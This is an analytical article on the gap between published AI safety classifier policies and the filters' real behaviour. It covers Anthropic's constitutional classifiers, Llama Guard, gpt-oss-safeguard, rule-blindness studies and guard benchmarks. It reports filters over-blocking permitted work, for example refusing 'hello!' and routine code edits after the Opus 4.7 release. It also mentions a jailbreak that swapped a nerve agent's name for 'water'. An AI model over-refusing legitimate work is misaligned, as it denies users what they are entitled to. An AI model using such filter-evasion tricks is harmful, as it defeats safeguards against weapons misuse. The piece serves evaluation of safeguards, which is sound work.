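# Do Published AI Safety Classifier Policies Create False Assurance?

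## What is a published classifier policy, and when does it give false assurance?

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually place filters around them. One such filter, a safety classifier, is a separate model that reads what a user sends or what the main AI system is about to return and decides whether to block or flag it. A classifier policy is the written statement of what the filter should block and allow. Several developers publish theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) printed the rules behind an experimental chemical-weapons filter at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the categories of harm that the company's Llama Guard filters assign. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of teen-safety rules that developers can give directly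 to a classifier.

Readers of a published classifier policy learn what the developer wants blocked. Enforcement is what the deployed filter, and the actions that follow from it, do to real traffic. Policy and enforcement diverge when the filter gives a different verdict from the one the policy calls for. Some divergence is unavoidable because every classifier makes mistakes. It becomes a problem when the published policy leaves people more confident in a safeguard than the safeguard's behaviour justifies, which is what "false assurance" means here.

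A classifier policy is also narrower than a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a service. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several ways the company enforces its usage policy. Anthropic runs classifiers that each detect particular kinds of violation, but it also adds instructions to a conversation to steer the reply, checks uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material, summarises activity to find accounts whose misuse shows only in aggregate, and warns or closes accounts. So a customer can break the usage policy in a way that no classifier is designed to detect. The public terms may not cover every customer either, since Anthropic reserves the right in its *Usage Policy* to tailor restrictions by contract for some government bodies. A ban in a usage policy is therefore rather poor evidence of what a filter will do,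 though it is good evidence of what ordinary customers have agreed to.

### How a written rule reaches the filter

Developers can connect a written policy to a classifier's verdicts by using the text to generate training data, giving it to the classifier along with each item, or taking from it only the names of the labels that the classifier assigns. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Sharma and colleagues, provides a rule that can be used to compare these methods: recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not.

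Sharma and colleagues generated training data from a classifier constitution, a natural-language policy that lists harmful and harmless topics. The harmful topics include acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any "Schedule-1" chemical, a Chemical Weapons Convention class that includes mustard gas. The harmless topics include the chemistry of cooking and high-school lab procedures. A language model without safety training wrote queries on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translated and paraphrased the results and rewrote some as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). The researchers trained two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, on this material and on ordinary harmless text.

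The constitution plays no part in the classifier's verdicts after training. The input classifier relies on a short description of its task and what it learned from training examples, so it can learn the wrong boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. A doctoral student's question about sulphur compounds, for example, is harder to classify than a cake recipe or a request for a nerve agent. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam set, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. They attributed these errors mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. The classifier can also miss requests that the constitution forbids. Anthropic reported that during a week-long public demonstration, some attackers got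 answers by replacing the name of the nerve agent Soman with "water". The constitution forbids recipes for chemical weapons whatever the agent is called, but the classifier had learned from examples that could not cover every case.

Training can also give a classifier rules that are not in its constitution. Sharma and colleagues got worse results when they started from a model that had already been through safety training. They say the likely reason is that such a model already has its own idea of harm. For example, it may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution singles out those used in chemical weapons. They also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a cipher or other coded communication, harmless or not. The paper includes that rule in the classifier's instructions, but it is in neither list of the constitution, so someone who read only the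 constitution would not know that a puzzle-maker's substitution cipher is prohibited.

The run-time route removes this particular gap between the policy text and the classifier's verdict. In the older method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of freely downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content together, reason about them in writing, and return a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples, ideally 400 to 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A developer who wants to change the mustard rule can edit the text, and the model receives the new version with the next item, without retraining.

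The model can still misapply the policy it is given. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it got the verdict right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these figures suggest, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 47%. But a developer who pastes a long rulebook into the prompt, much like the test, asks the model to apply many rules at once, and OpenAI warns that each added policy slightly reduces accuracy. The model might classify a mustard-gas recipe correctly when given only the weapons rule but incorrectly when given a dozen other rules as well.

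The rule can fail in two other ways. OpenAI cautions that the model's written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to interpret, so an explanation that cites the mustard rule does not prove that the rule decided the case. The reasoning model may also never receive the item. Because that model is slow and expensive, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in domains such as biology and self-harm, and passes on only what they flag. If a developer did the same for chemistry, a recipe that the small classifier missed would go through without being checked against the policy.

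Llama Guard shows the loosest connection. Its policy is a hazard taxonomy, a list of named harm categories that the classifier is trained to assign. Meta gives fourteen, from "Violent Crimes" to "Code Interpreter Abuse", and the model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Mustard gas belongs under S9, "Indiscriminate Weapons", while mustard the condiment belongs under no category. The taxonomy handles both of these cases, but the name "Indiscriminate Weapons" is not enough to decide whether a historian may ask how armies produced the gas in 1917.

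*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first version, makes this gap explicit by separating the taxonomy, which supplies the classes, from the "risk guidelines", which set where the line falls within each class. In practice, Meta's in-house red team (staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems) drew the line by labelling 13,997 prompts and the responses to them. The category that then covered chemical weapons, "Guns & Illegal Weapons", had 166 of the prompts, while "Criminal Planning" had 3,915. The printed list gives each category one line, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that one rested on over twenty times as many examples as the other.

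Llama Guard's prompt can do more than name the labels. Meta lets developers replace the bare names with full descriptions and edit them, and Inan and colleagues trained the first version to respect such changes by deleting the violated category from some prompts and relabelling those examples "safe". Used this way, Llama Guard starts to resemble gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI's guide oversimplifies slightly when it lists Llama Guard among "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies. Experiments are needed to determine how closely any of these classifiers follows the text in its prompt.

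### Counting the errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate its classifier policy. The filter catches 900 of the violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other requests. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Violates the policy | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 3,996 | 4,896 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 995,004 | 995,104 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

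Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags, here 3,996 out of 999,000, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that do violate the policy, here 900 out of 4,896, or about 18%. More than four out of five flags in this example are wrong, despite the low false positive rate, because permitted requests outnumber violations by 999 to one. If 10,000 of the million requests were violations and the filter's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 69%. Accuracy, the share of all items the filter classifies correctly, would be the least informative figure to publish. It is 99.6% for this filter, but would be 99.9% for a filter that never flagged anything.

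Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter acts. Llama Guard 3 bases its score on the probability of the first token it generates, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue page. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The constitution includes none of these limits, although they considerably affect which requests are blocked.

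The same paper gives some idea of how much a filter's refusals can change while its policy covers the same subject. An early prototype, built mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. When Sharma and colleagues applied an improved method to the prototype's constitution, the false positive rate on that traffic was about 1.74%. The comparison is imperfect because the improvements included a longer list of harmless topics as well as new thresholds and more varied training data. Still, readers could not have told from the list of forbidden topics which of the two filters was running.

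Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random violating item above a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, a high value does not show how many violations a deployed filter misses, or how many legitimate requests it blocks, at the threshold it uses.

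Even a false positive rate means little unless readers know which test produced it. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page reports a rate of 2.8% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, with the same fourteen categories in both cases. Both tests are sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

### From divergence to false assurance

A divergence is a fault in a filter. It becomes false assurance only if three things hold together:

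1. The published text implies a claim about enforcement.
2. Someone relies on that claim.
3. Enforcement diverges from the text by enough to matter to that person.

Published texts differ greatly in how much they claim. A bare list of categories commits the developer to very little. Sharma and colleagues write that a reader can interpret their classifiers' "intended behavior" from the constitution, and the word "intended" limits the claim to what the classifiers are meant to do. OpenAI's guide goes further and describes a model that "can reliably interpret and enforce your own written standards". That is a claim about performance, and a developer who reads it could reasonably hold OpenAI to it.

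Reliance means acting differently because of the claim. A school might buy one service over another, or a regulator might accept the policy in place of a test. A security researcher who reads the policy and then spends a week attacking the filter has not relied on the claim, so she is not misled if she finds that the filter behaves differently from the policy.

How much divergence matters depends on who is relying on the policy and for what. In the invented example, the filter misses 100 violations. A customer may not mind if the policy concerns spam, but if it concerns mustard gas, a regulator who took the text to mean that the recipes were blocked has been badly misled. The 3,996 wrongly flagged requests also matter. A chemistry teacher might sign up because the policy lists high-school lab procedures as harmless, then find her lesson plans refused. The policy has given her false assurance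 too. The developer cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, because a threshold that refuses fewer harmless requests also lets more violations through.

A developer can publish a policy without making any claim about enforcement, by stating that the text describes an aim the filter will sometimes miss. Some already come close. Inan and colleagues note that their taxonomy is not intended as a comprehensive measure of how well the model mitigates risk, and Anthropic warned that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across nearly all questions in a field). When such a warning is in plain view, the first condition fails, and a large divergence between policy and filter is a reason to fix the filter rather than a deception. But the warning has to appear where readers will see it. OpenAI promises in the user guide that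 gpt-oss-safeguard will tell developers why it made a decision, but cautions in the technical report that the stated reasoning may not reflect the policy.

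## Does the written rule decide the classifier's verdict?

Suppose a privacy rule gives a company 90 days to delete customer data, and a classifier reads a case in which the company kept the data for 400 days. The right verdict is "violation". The verdict should change if someone deletes the rule from the classifier's input, or replaces it with an unrelated rule about advertising or a looser one that allows 500 days, because nothing in the input would then forbid keeping the data for 400 days. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, describe a deployed filter that flags this case correctly but still flags it when the rule is gone. They use the term "rule blindness" for a classifier's failure to change its verdict when someone removes or replaces the rule it is supposed to apply.

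Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the fact that a classifier ignores the written rule. Such a classifier gets the 400-day case and similar cases right as long as the policy agrees with what the classifier already treats as bad. It makes mistakes when the policy is unusual or when the developer amends it.

### Taking the rule away

Sadhu and colleagues at Lexsi Labs started from OmniCompliance, a collection of cases in 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains. Each case pairs a rule with a scenario. The researchers removed a field stating the outcome, such as a fine, because it gave away the answer. They then altered the rules in three ways: deleting them, shuffling them among the cases in a domain, and replacing them with rules from a different domain.

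They ran this test on their own activation probe, a detector that needs little compute. The probe compares a language model's internal activations on a case with those the model produces on known compliant cases and known violations, and checks which are closer. The researchers refitted the probe for each condition and averaged the results over the 20 domains.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
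| Scenario and correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario, no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario and a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario and a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule, no scenario | 0.563 |

Removing the rule caused no significant drop in any of the 20 domains, while removing the scenario caused a significant drop in 19. Four larger language models gave nearly the same results, although two of them showed small but significant drops in two domains each.

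These figures show only that a classifier can score well on OmniCompliance without the rule. The researchers refitted the probe every time, so it could learn from the many cues that remained in the scenarios. A model that only counts words scored 0.931 without any rule, and a detector of positive and negative sentiment, fitted on film reviews, averaged 0.914. A scenario that ends in a violation evidently sounds negative, so even a classifier that could apply rules perfectly would have had little need to. The experiment does not show what a classifier does when the scenario alone is not enough to decide the verdict.

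### Crossing rules with scenarios

An obvious remedy is to hold the scenario fixed and vary the rule. Sadhu and colleagues first built 208 pairs of this kind, each with one scenario, a rule that permits it and a rule that prohibits it. But a detector could pass that test by noticing whether the rule sounds strict, without considering the scenario at all. So they built a second set in which each item crosses two rules with two scenarios. The data-deletion rule, rewritten in this form with invented numbers, looks like this:

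| | Customer record kept 400 days | Tax record kept 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: delete customer records within 90 days and tax records within 500 | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: delete customer records within 500 days and tax records within 90 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the answer. A classifier that ignores the rule has to give the same verdict in both cells of a column, so it gets exactly one of them right and can never get all four cells right. Tossing a coin for each cell would get all four right 6.25% of the time.

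The real set has 200 such quadruples in eight domains. Each label comes from comparing two numbers, not from anyone's judgment. In one quadruple, a bank may apply lighter checks to dormant accounts below a limit. The limit differs for retail and institutional accounts, and the account in question holds $2,500.

| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.500 | 0% |
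| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The two Llama 3.1 rows concern the same general-purpose model with the same rules and scenarios. When it had to answer with a single token, it did no better than chance, but when it could write out its reasoning first, it solved about three quarters of the quadruples. The sample was only 40 quadruples, with one prompt and one random seed. (The percentage fits 29 out of 39, so one quadruple probably went unscored.) The 95% confidence interval, 59% to 85%, is still far above anything else in the table. Sadhu and colleagues claim only that this shows the cases are solvable, since they did not give the other detectors the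 same amount of computation. That limit is fair, but the gap suggests that fast classifiers are the most likely to have this problem.

### The right clause and the wrong verdict

Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is designed to follow whichever policy it receives. For each of 200 violating cases from the crossed set, Sadhu and colleagues gave LPG a list containing the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. The researchers then edited the lists and counted how many of those 182 verdicts changed to "safe".

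Removing the violated rule changed 81 of the 182 verdicts (44.5%), whether the irrelevant policies were kept or removed. In the other 101 cases, LPG kept flagging content that no longer broke any rule it was given. Replacing the violated rule with its permissive counterpart changed only 13 verdicts (7.1%), so LPG still flagged 169 cases that the policy now expressly allowed.

Yet LPG was good at finding the relevant clause, correctly naming the position of the violated rule 91 to 95% of the time. It was also fairly stable under edits that should make no difference. It gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time when the researchers reordered the list, and it wrongly cleared only 2.7% of the cases when they added more irrelevant policies. So a general sensitivity to edits does not explain the result.

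Oddly, deleting a rule changed six times as many verdicts as reversing it. One explanation is that LPG flags cases because the policy has a rule on the subject, whatever that rule permits. If so, in the deletion example it would cite the clause on customer records and flag the case, and it would do much the same if the clause allowed 500 days. A compliance officer who saw the correct clause cited beside the verdict would assume that the clause had decided it. This is a measured instance of the danger OpenAI warned of for gpt-oss-safeguard.

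In nearly half of these cases (44.5%), LPG's verdict depended on whether the rule was present. The rule's content barely mattered. The 44.5% figure also qualifies the claim in the preprint's abstract that deleting the rule left accuracy unchanged for every guard the researchers tested.

### How far the audit reaches

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard failed the crossed test, but they could not have followed the rule because, according to the researchers, they are fixed-taxonomy classifiers that never receive it. A company that relied on one of them to enforce a 90-day deletion rule would have chosen the wrong tool. Their scores don't measure, however, whether Llama Guard respects the categories that Meta publishes for it. LPG is the only purpose-built guard model in the audit that received the rule and failed to apply it, which is weak evidence for a claim about guards in general.

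The subject matter also limits the result. The work is a preprint, mostly about regulatory compliance, and every item in the crossed set requires comparing a number with a threshold. That comparison is hard without intermediate steps, and many classifier policies rarely require it. A rule against nerve agent recipes, for example, has no numerical threshold such as a 90-day limit. Rule blindness might be milder for such rules, or it might be equally bad but harder to notice, because the rule and the classifier's prior idea of harm nearly always agree.

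Sadhu and colleagues did not audit two of the systems described in the previous section. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons in writing before it answers, so it is closer to the configuration that did well than to the ones that failed. The second, a constitution-trained classifier, has no rule in its input to delete, so the equivalent experiment would be to change a line of the constitution, regenerate the training data, retrain, and see which verdicts change.

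### The same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with images, using a different design. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with sets of policies to make 2,000 combinations. All but three of the images are allowed in some combinations and blocked in others. A policy for medical education may allow nudity in a clinical picture, for instance, while a family-safety policy blocks all nudity. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon, and software then produced the labels by applying each policy's rules to the majority answers.

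Song and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. They also report a policy shift score, based on pairs in which the image stays the same but the correct verdict changes with the policy. A pair counts only if the guard gets both verdicts right, so a guard that always gives the same verdict for an image, regardless of the policy, scores zero.

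| Guard or model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B almost never adjusted correctly to a change of policy, while GPT-5.4 did so in nearly half of the pairs. Their F1 scores don't show this difference, since GuardReasoner-VL-3B's is slightly higher. The general-purpose models adjusted better than the specialised guards, but the best one in the table still failed about half the time.

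The last row is contrary evidence. The researchers built PolicyShiftGuard themselves and trained it on matched pairs in which one policy permits an image and another blocks it. The training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is clearly higher under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, the 7B version's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. The full version still had a policy shift score of 70.4 on policies that were not in its training data. It usually decides within five tokens, so rule blindness isn't inevitable in fast classifiers.

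Reasoning before answering does not always improve a model's scores either. It raised the policy shift score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from a tenth of a second to about 13 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to reason, its scores fell.

This benchmark's pairs resemble the design that Sadhu and colleagues abandoned, because the image stays fixed while the policy varies. A model could get some pairs right without checking what the picture contains, by learning that family-safety policies usually block and medical ones usually allow. Ordinary accuracy partly guards against this, since such a model would do badly on harmless pictures under strict policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 69.9% accurate on the unfamiliar policies, compared with 90.0% for human annotators.

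### How much of a written policy do guards catch?

The tests described so far vary the rule, while two larger benchmarks keep the rules or labels fixed and measure how many violations guards catch. This catch rate matters to anyone who assumes a published list of harms describes what gets blocked.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws over 1,000 safety rules in eight domains from more than 150 official policy documents, ranging from platform rules to the EU AI Act. Language models then generated content that broke each rule, along with harmless content on the same subject. Results across 19 guards varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the cybersecurity violations but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. Newer versions did not always do better. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of violations of European data-protection rules, compared with 24.5% for the larger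 version 3 model and 3.4% for version 4.

Kang and colleagues also found that guards tend to let violations through rather than block harmless content. Their main results give F1 and recall, and an F1 above recall implies that precision is higher still. On the finance rules, 14 of the 19 guards had an F1 above their recall, two showed the reverse, and three caught almost nothing. WildGuard had an F1 of 86.5 and a recall of 77.1% on those rules, which implies a precision of roughly 98%. A flag from such a guard is nearly always correct, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the content is permitted.

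In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and found that some well-known models also had higher precision than recall. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 33.3%, while the figures for gpt-oss-safeguard were 80.7% and 24.9%. Llama Guard caught 80.7% of the prompts labelled as violence but 12.1% of those labelled as profanity.

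The labels in this benchmark come from the source datasets, and for most of the prompts from an automatic toxicity score. They don't represent any guard's own rules, so the results don't show that the guards ignore their policies. Meta's taxonomy for Llama Guard has no category for profanity, so a filter that follows it should miss most profanity. gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever text its operator supplies, so its recall depends partly on that text. The rules that Kang and colleagues collected have the same problem, because Meta never promised that Llama Guard would enforce the EU AI Act. Both benchmarks are good evidence that a guard's coverage is uneven, but not that it departs from a particular published policy.

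Harsh and colleagues give one clear example of something a policy text leaves out. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator decides whether to block controversial prompts. Blocking them gave the highest recall of all 14 guards, 84.0%, with a precision of 68.8%. Allowing them cut recall to 46.8%, which ranked tenth, and raised precision to 89.1%. The model and its categories were the same in both cases.

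### Guards trained to follow changing policies

PolicyShiftGuard has counterparts for text. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a family of guards on conversations paired with about 40,000 different policies, built from rules such as "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". They tested the guards on DynaBench, a set of 543 handcrafted examples whose rules do not appear in the training data. Some DynaBench policies explicitly allow what a standard filter would block, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even though Hoover and colleagues supplied the policy through its custom-category feature.

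How well a model applied the written policies depended mostly on its training. A 4B general-purpose model had an F1 of 26.7 on DynaBench before further training, 33.3 after training on conventional safety data, and 75.4 after training on the DynaBench policies.

AdaGuard is a later family of guards for AI agents that use tools. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained it on records of agents' actions, paired with policies of one to 100 rules. Some training examples keep the same record but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy so that the verdict changes, which is the kind of change that LPG missed. Their test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 1,000 examples, half of them violations. DynaBench is also almost evenly split, so guessing would score about 50% on either.

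| Guard or model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard-8B also identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 77.1% of the AdaptiveSafety examples, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. But each specialist did best on the test its own developers built. DynaGuard-8B scored 16 percentage points lower on AdaptiveSafety, and AdaGuard-8B scored almost 13 points lower on DynaBench. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar material, since AdaptiveSafety consists of agents' actions and DynaBench of customer conversations. An operator's own policy and traffic will also be unfamiliar, so the lower figure in each row is probably the better guide to how a classifier will perform for that operator.

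Feng and colleagues describe the quality of AdaGuard's explanations as unverified. During training, they rewarded correct verdicts and well-formed output but did not check whether the explanations were factually correct.

### Benchmarks that a word count can pass

High scores on a policy benchmark are evidence of rule-following only if the benchmark requires following the rule. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven public compliance benchmarks with a bag-of-words model, which uses only word counts. They judged four of them too easy to show whether a detector follows the rule. The model reached an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench from the conversation alone, 0.957 on AIReg-Bench from the documents alone, even though human experts supplied the labels, and 0.931 on OmniCompliance from the scenarios. On the fourth, SafePyramid, the conversation alone doesn't predict the answer, but the text of the rule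 does, with a score above 0.90.

This probably happens because people building such datasets decide that an example will be a violation before they write the conversation or have a language model write it, and that decision affects the word choice. Benchmarks that get their labels in other ways can avoid this. On IFEval, where software checks whether a response followed a formatting instruction, the same word-count model scored only 0.574.

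This damages DynaGuard's results less than the figure of 0.982 suggests. The word-count model got that score by training on part of the DynaBench test set and predicting the rest. When Sadhu and colleagues instead trained it on the benchmark's published training data, which DynaGuard also learned from, its F1 on the test set was only 0.51 to 0.61. DynaGuard-8B's 0.73 is clearly better, so it did not reach that score by memorising telltale words from its training data.

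A guard could still exploit subtler cues in the conversations, and LPG apparently did. When Sadhu and colleagues tested it on DynaBench, its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. They think the policy text left too little room for the conversation in LPG's limited input window. Whatever the cause, LPG did very well without a policy or any prior exposure to the test set, so a good DynaBench score is not proof that a guard applied the policy.

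There is also some direct but second-hand evidence on DynaGuard. Sadhu and colleagues report that LPG's developers removed the violated policy from the input of two other guards, including DynaGuard-8B, and that these guards then switched to "safe" only 64% and 36% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues did not check AdaptiveSafety, so their work does not show how well a word count would do on it. Its value as a test of whether a guard follows the policy depends on how many of its examples come in pairs that differ only in the policy. A guard that ignored the policy would get half of those wrong, so it could reach AdaGuard's 89.5% only if such pairs made up no more than about a fifth of the set. If they make up much more, AdaGuard must be following the policy to a considerable degree. Scoring the pairs together, as PolicyShiftBench does, would settle whether it is.

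### What the text alone supports

A reader who has only the text of a classifier policy can reasonably infer which subjects the developer wanted the filter to detect. The reader can also reasonably expect the filter to flag plain violations that most people would call harmful more often than harmless requests, although how much more often varies widely by category.

The policy's finer details deserve much less confidence. These thresholds, exceptions and permissions, such as a 90-day limit or a clause that lets historians discuss chemical weapons, depart from a general sense of what sounds bad, and the experiments found that many classifiers rely on that sense. Amendments deserve the least confidence. A developer might change the 90-day limit to 500 days, for example, but LPG kept its old verdict in 169 of 182 such cases.

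Some classifiers do better, partly because they reason before answering or because their developers trained them on pairs of policies that disagree. A reader could have more trust in the details of a policy if it governed a classifier of that kind and the developer had tested the classifier on such pairs. But two developers could publish identical policies, one using a filter like PolicyShiftGuard and the other a filter like LPG, and readers could not tell from the rules which developer used which filter.

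## What happened when Anthropic's published rules met live traffic?

Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly changed both its filters and the texts that describe them, and it announced most of the changes itself. The record includes user complaints, a government intervention, and a decision that the company reversed within two days, none of which a benchmark can capture. Anthropic produced nearly all of the figures itself.

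### The 2025 test system and its successor

In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the margin of error was symmetrical and the sample was as compatible with an increase of 0.76 points as with no increase.

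The published rules and the published results also come from different versions of the system. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the constitution printed in the paper deals with chemical weapons. In a bug bounty, 183 people attacked the prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The 4.4% and 0.38-point figures come from an updated version, which had faced only automated attacks. The public demonstration that followed used a chemical-weapons version, and one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

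None of these filters was protecting Anthropic's customers, since Sharma and colleagues described deployment on production systems as a future step. The bug bounty tested the robustness of one version, and the low refusal figure of 0.38 points came from another. The researchers said which version produced each result, so only a hasty reader would credit both to a single filter.

The successor came in January 2026 with better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. During one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It increases compute use by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal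 jailbreak.

The 0.05% comes from live traffic, so it is better evidence about enforcement than the 2025 figures. But it covers only harmless queries, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how many harmful ones got through that month. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also a rate per attempt, and an attacker who finds a vulnerability can reuse it. The system also covered a narrow subject, so a customer who took 0.05% as the error rate of Anthropic's filters in general would have been surprised in April.

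### The filter on Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new filter for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that the company wanted to try the filter on this model before widely releasing its more capable "Mythos-class" models. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two categories of blocked activity. "Prohibited use" is almost always malicious, like writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" includes work that defenders also do, like exploiting a vulnerability to prove it is real. Security professionals could apply for an exemption from the second category through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

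Changing a setting from true to false belongs in neither category, but a user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, that the filter had blocked that edit and a request to write "Hello, world!". In another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, someone building a work scheduler for an assembly line got the same error after typing "hello!". The reply on the forum was that Opus 4.7 had stricter cyber safeguards than version 4.6, so a project that used to work might now trigger them. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reported more than 30 such complaints in April on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Users complained of blocked Russian prompts, structural biology tasks and cybersecurity teaching material.

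These complaints are weak evidence of how often the filter went wrong, because there are only thirty reports and no count of total requests. Outsiders also cannot see what else the classifier was checking. According to Anthropic's help pages for later models, the classifiers check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so something in the scheduler project may have caused the "hello!" block. SC Media also reported that approved exemptions did not work when customers used the API (the interface through which software calls the model). Some of those customers may have been using the wrong account, since an approval applies to only one organisation's account. Even if both explanations are right, a developer could not have predicted the blocks from reading the two categories.

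The error message made matters worse by saying that Anthropic had blocked the request under its Usage Policy, which suggested that the user had broken a rule. Typing "hello!" breaks no rule, so the message presented a classifier's mistake as an application of the policy. By July, the help page warned that even approved users might find legitimate work blocked.

### Fable 5 and two very different percentages

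On June 9, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with new classifiers. When these classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of having Fable 5 refuse it, and notified the user. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

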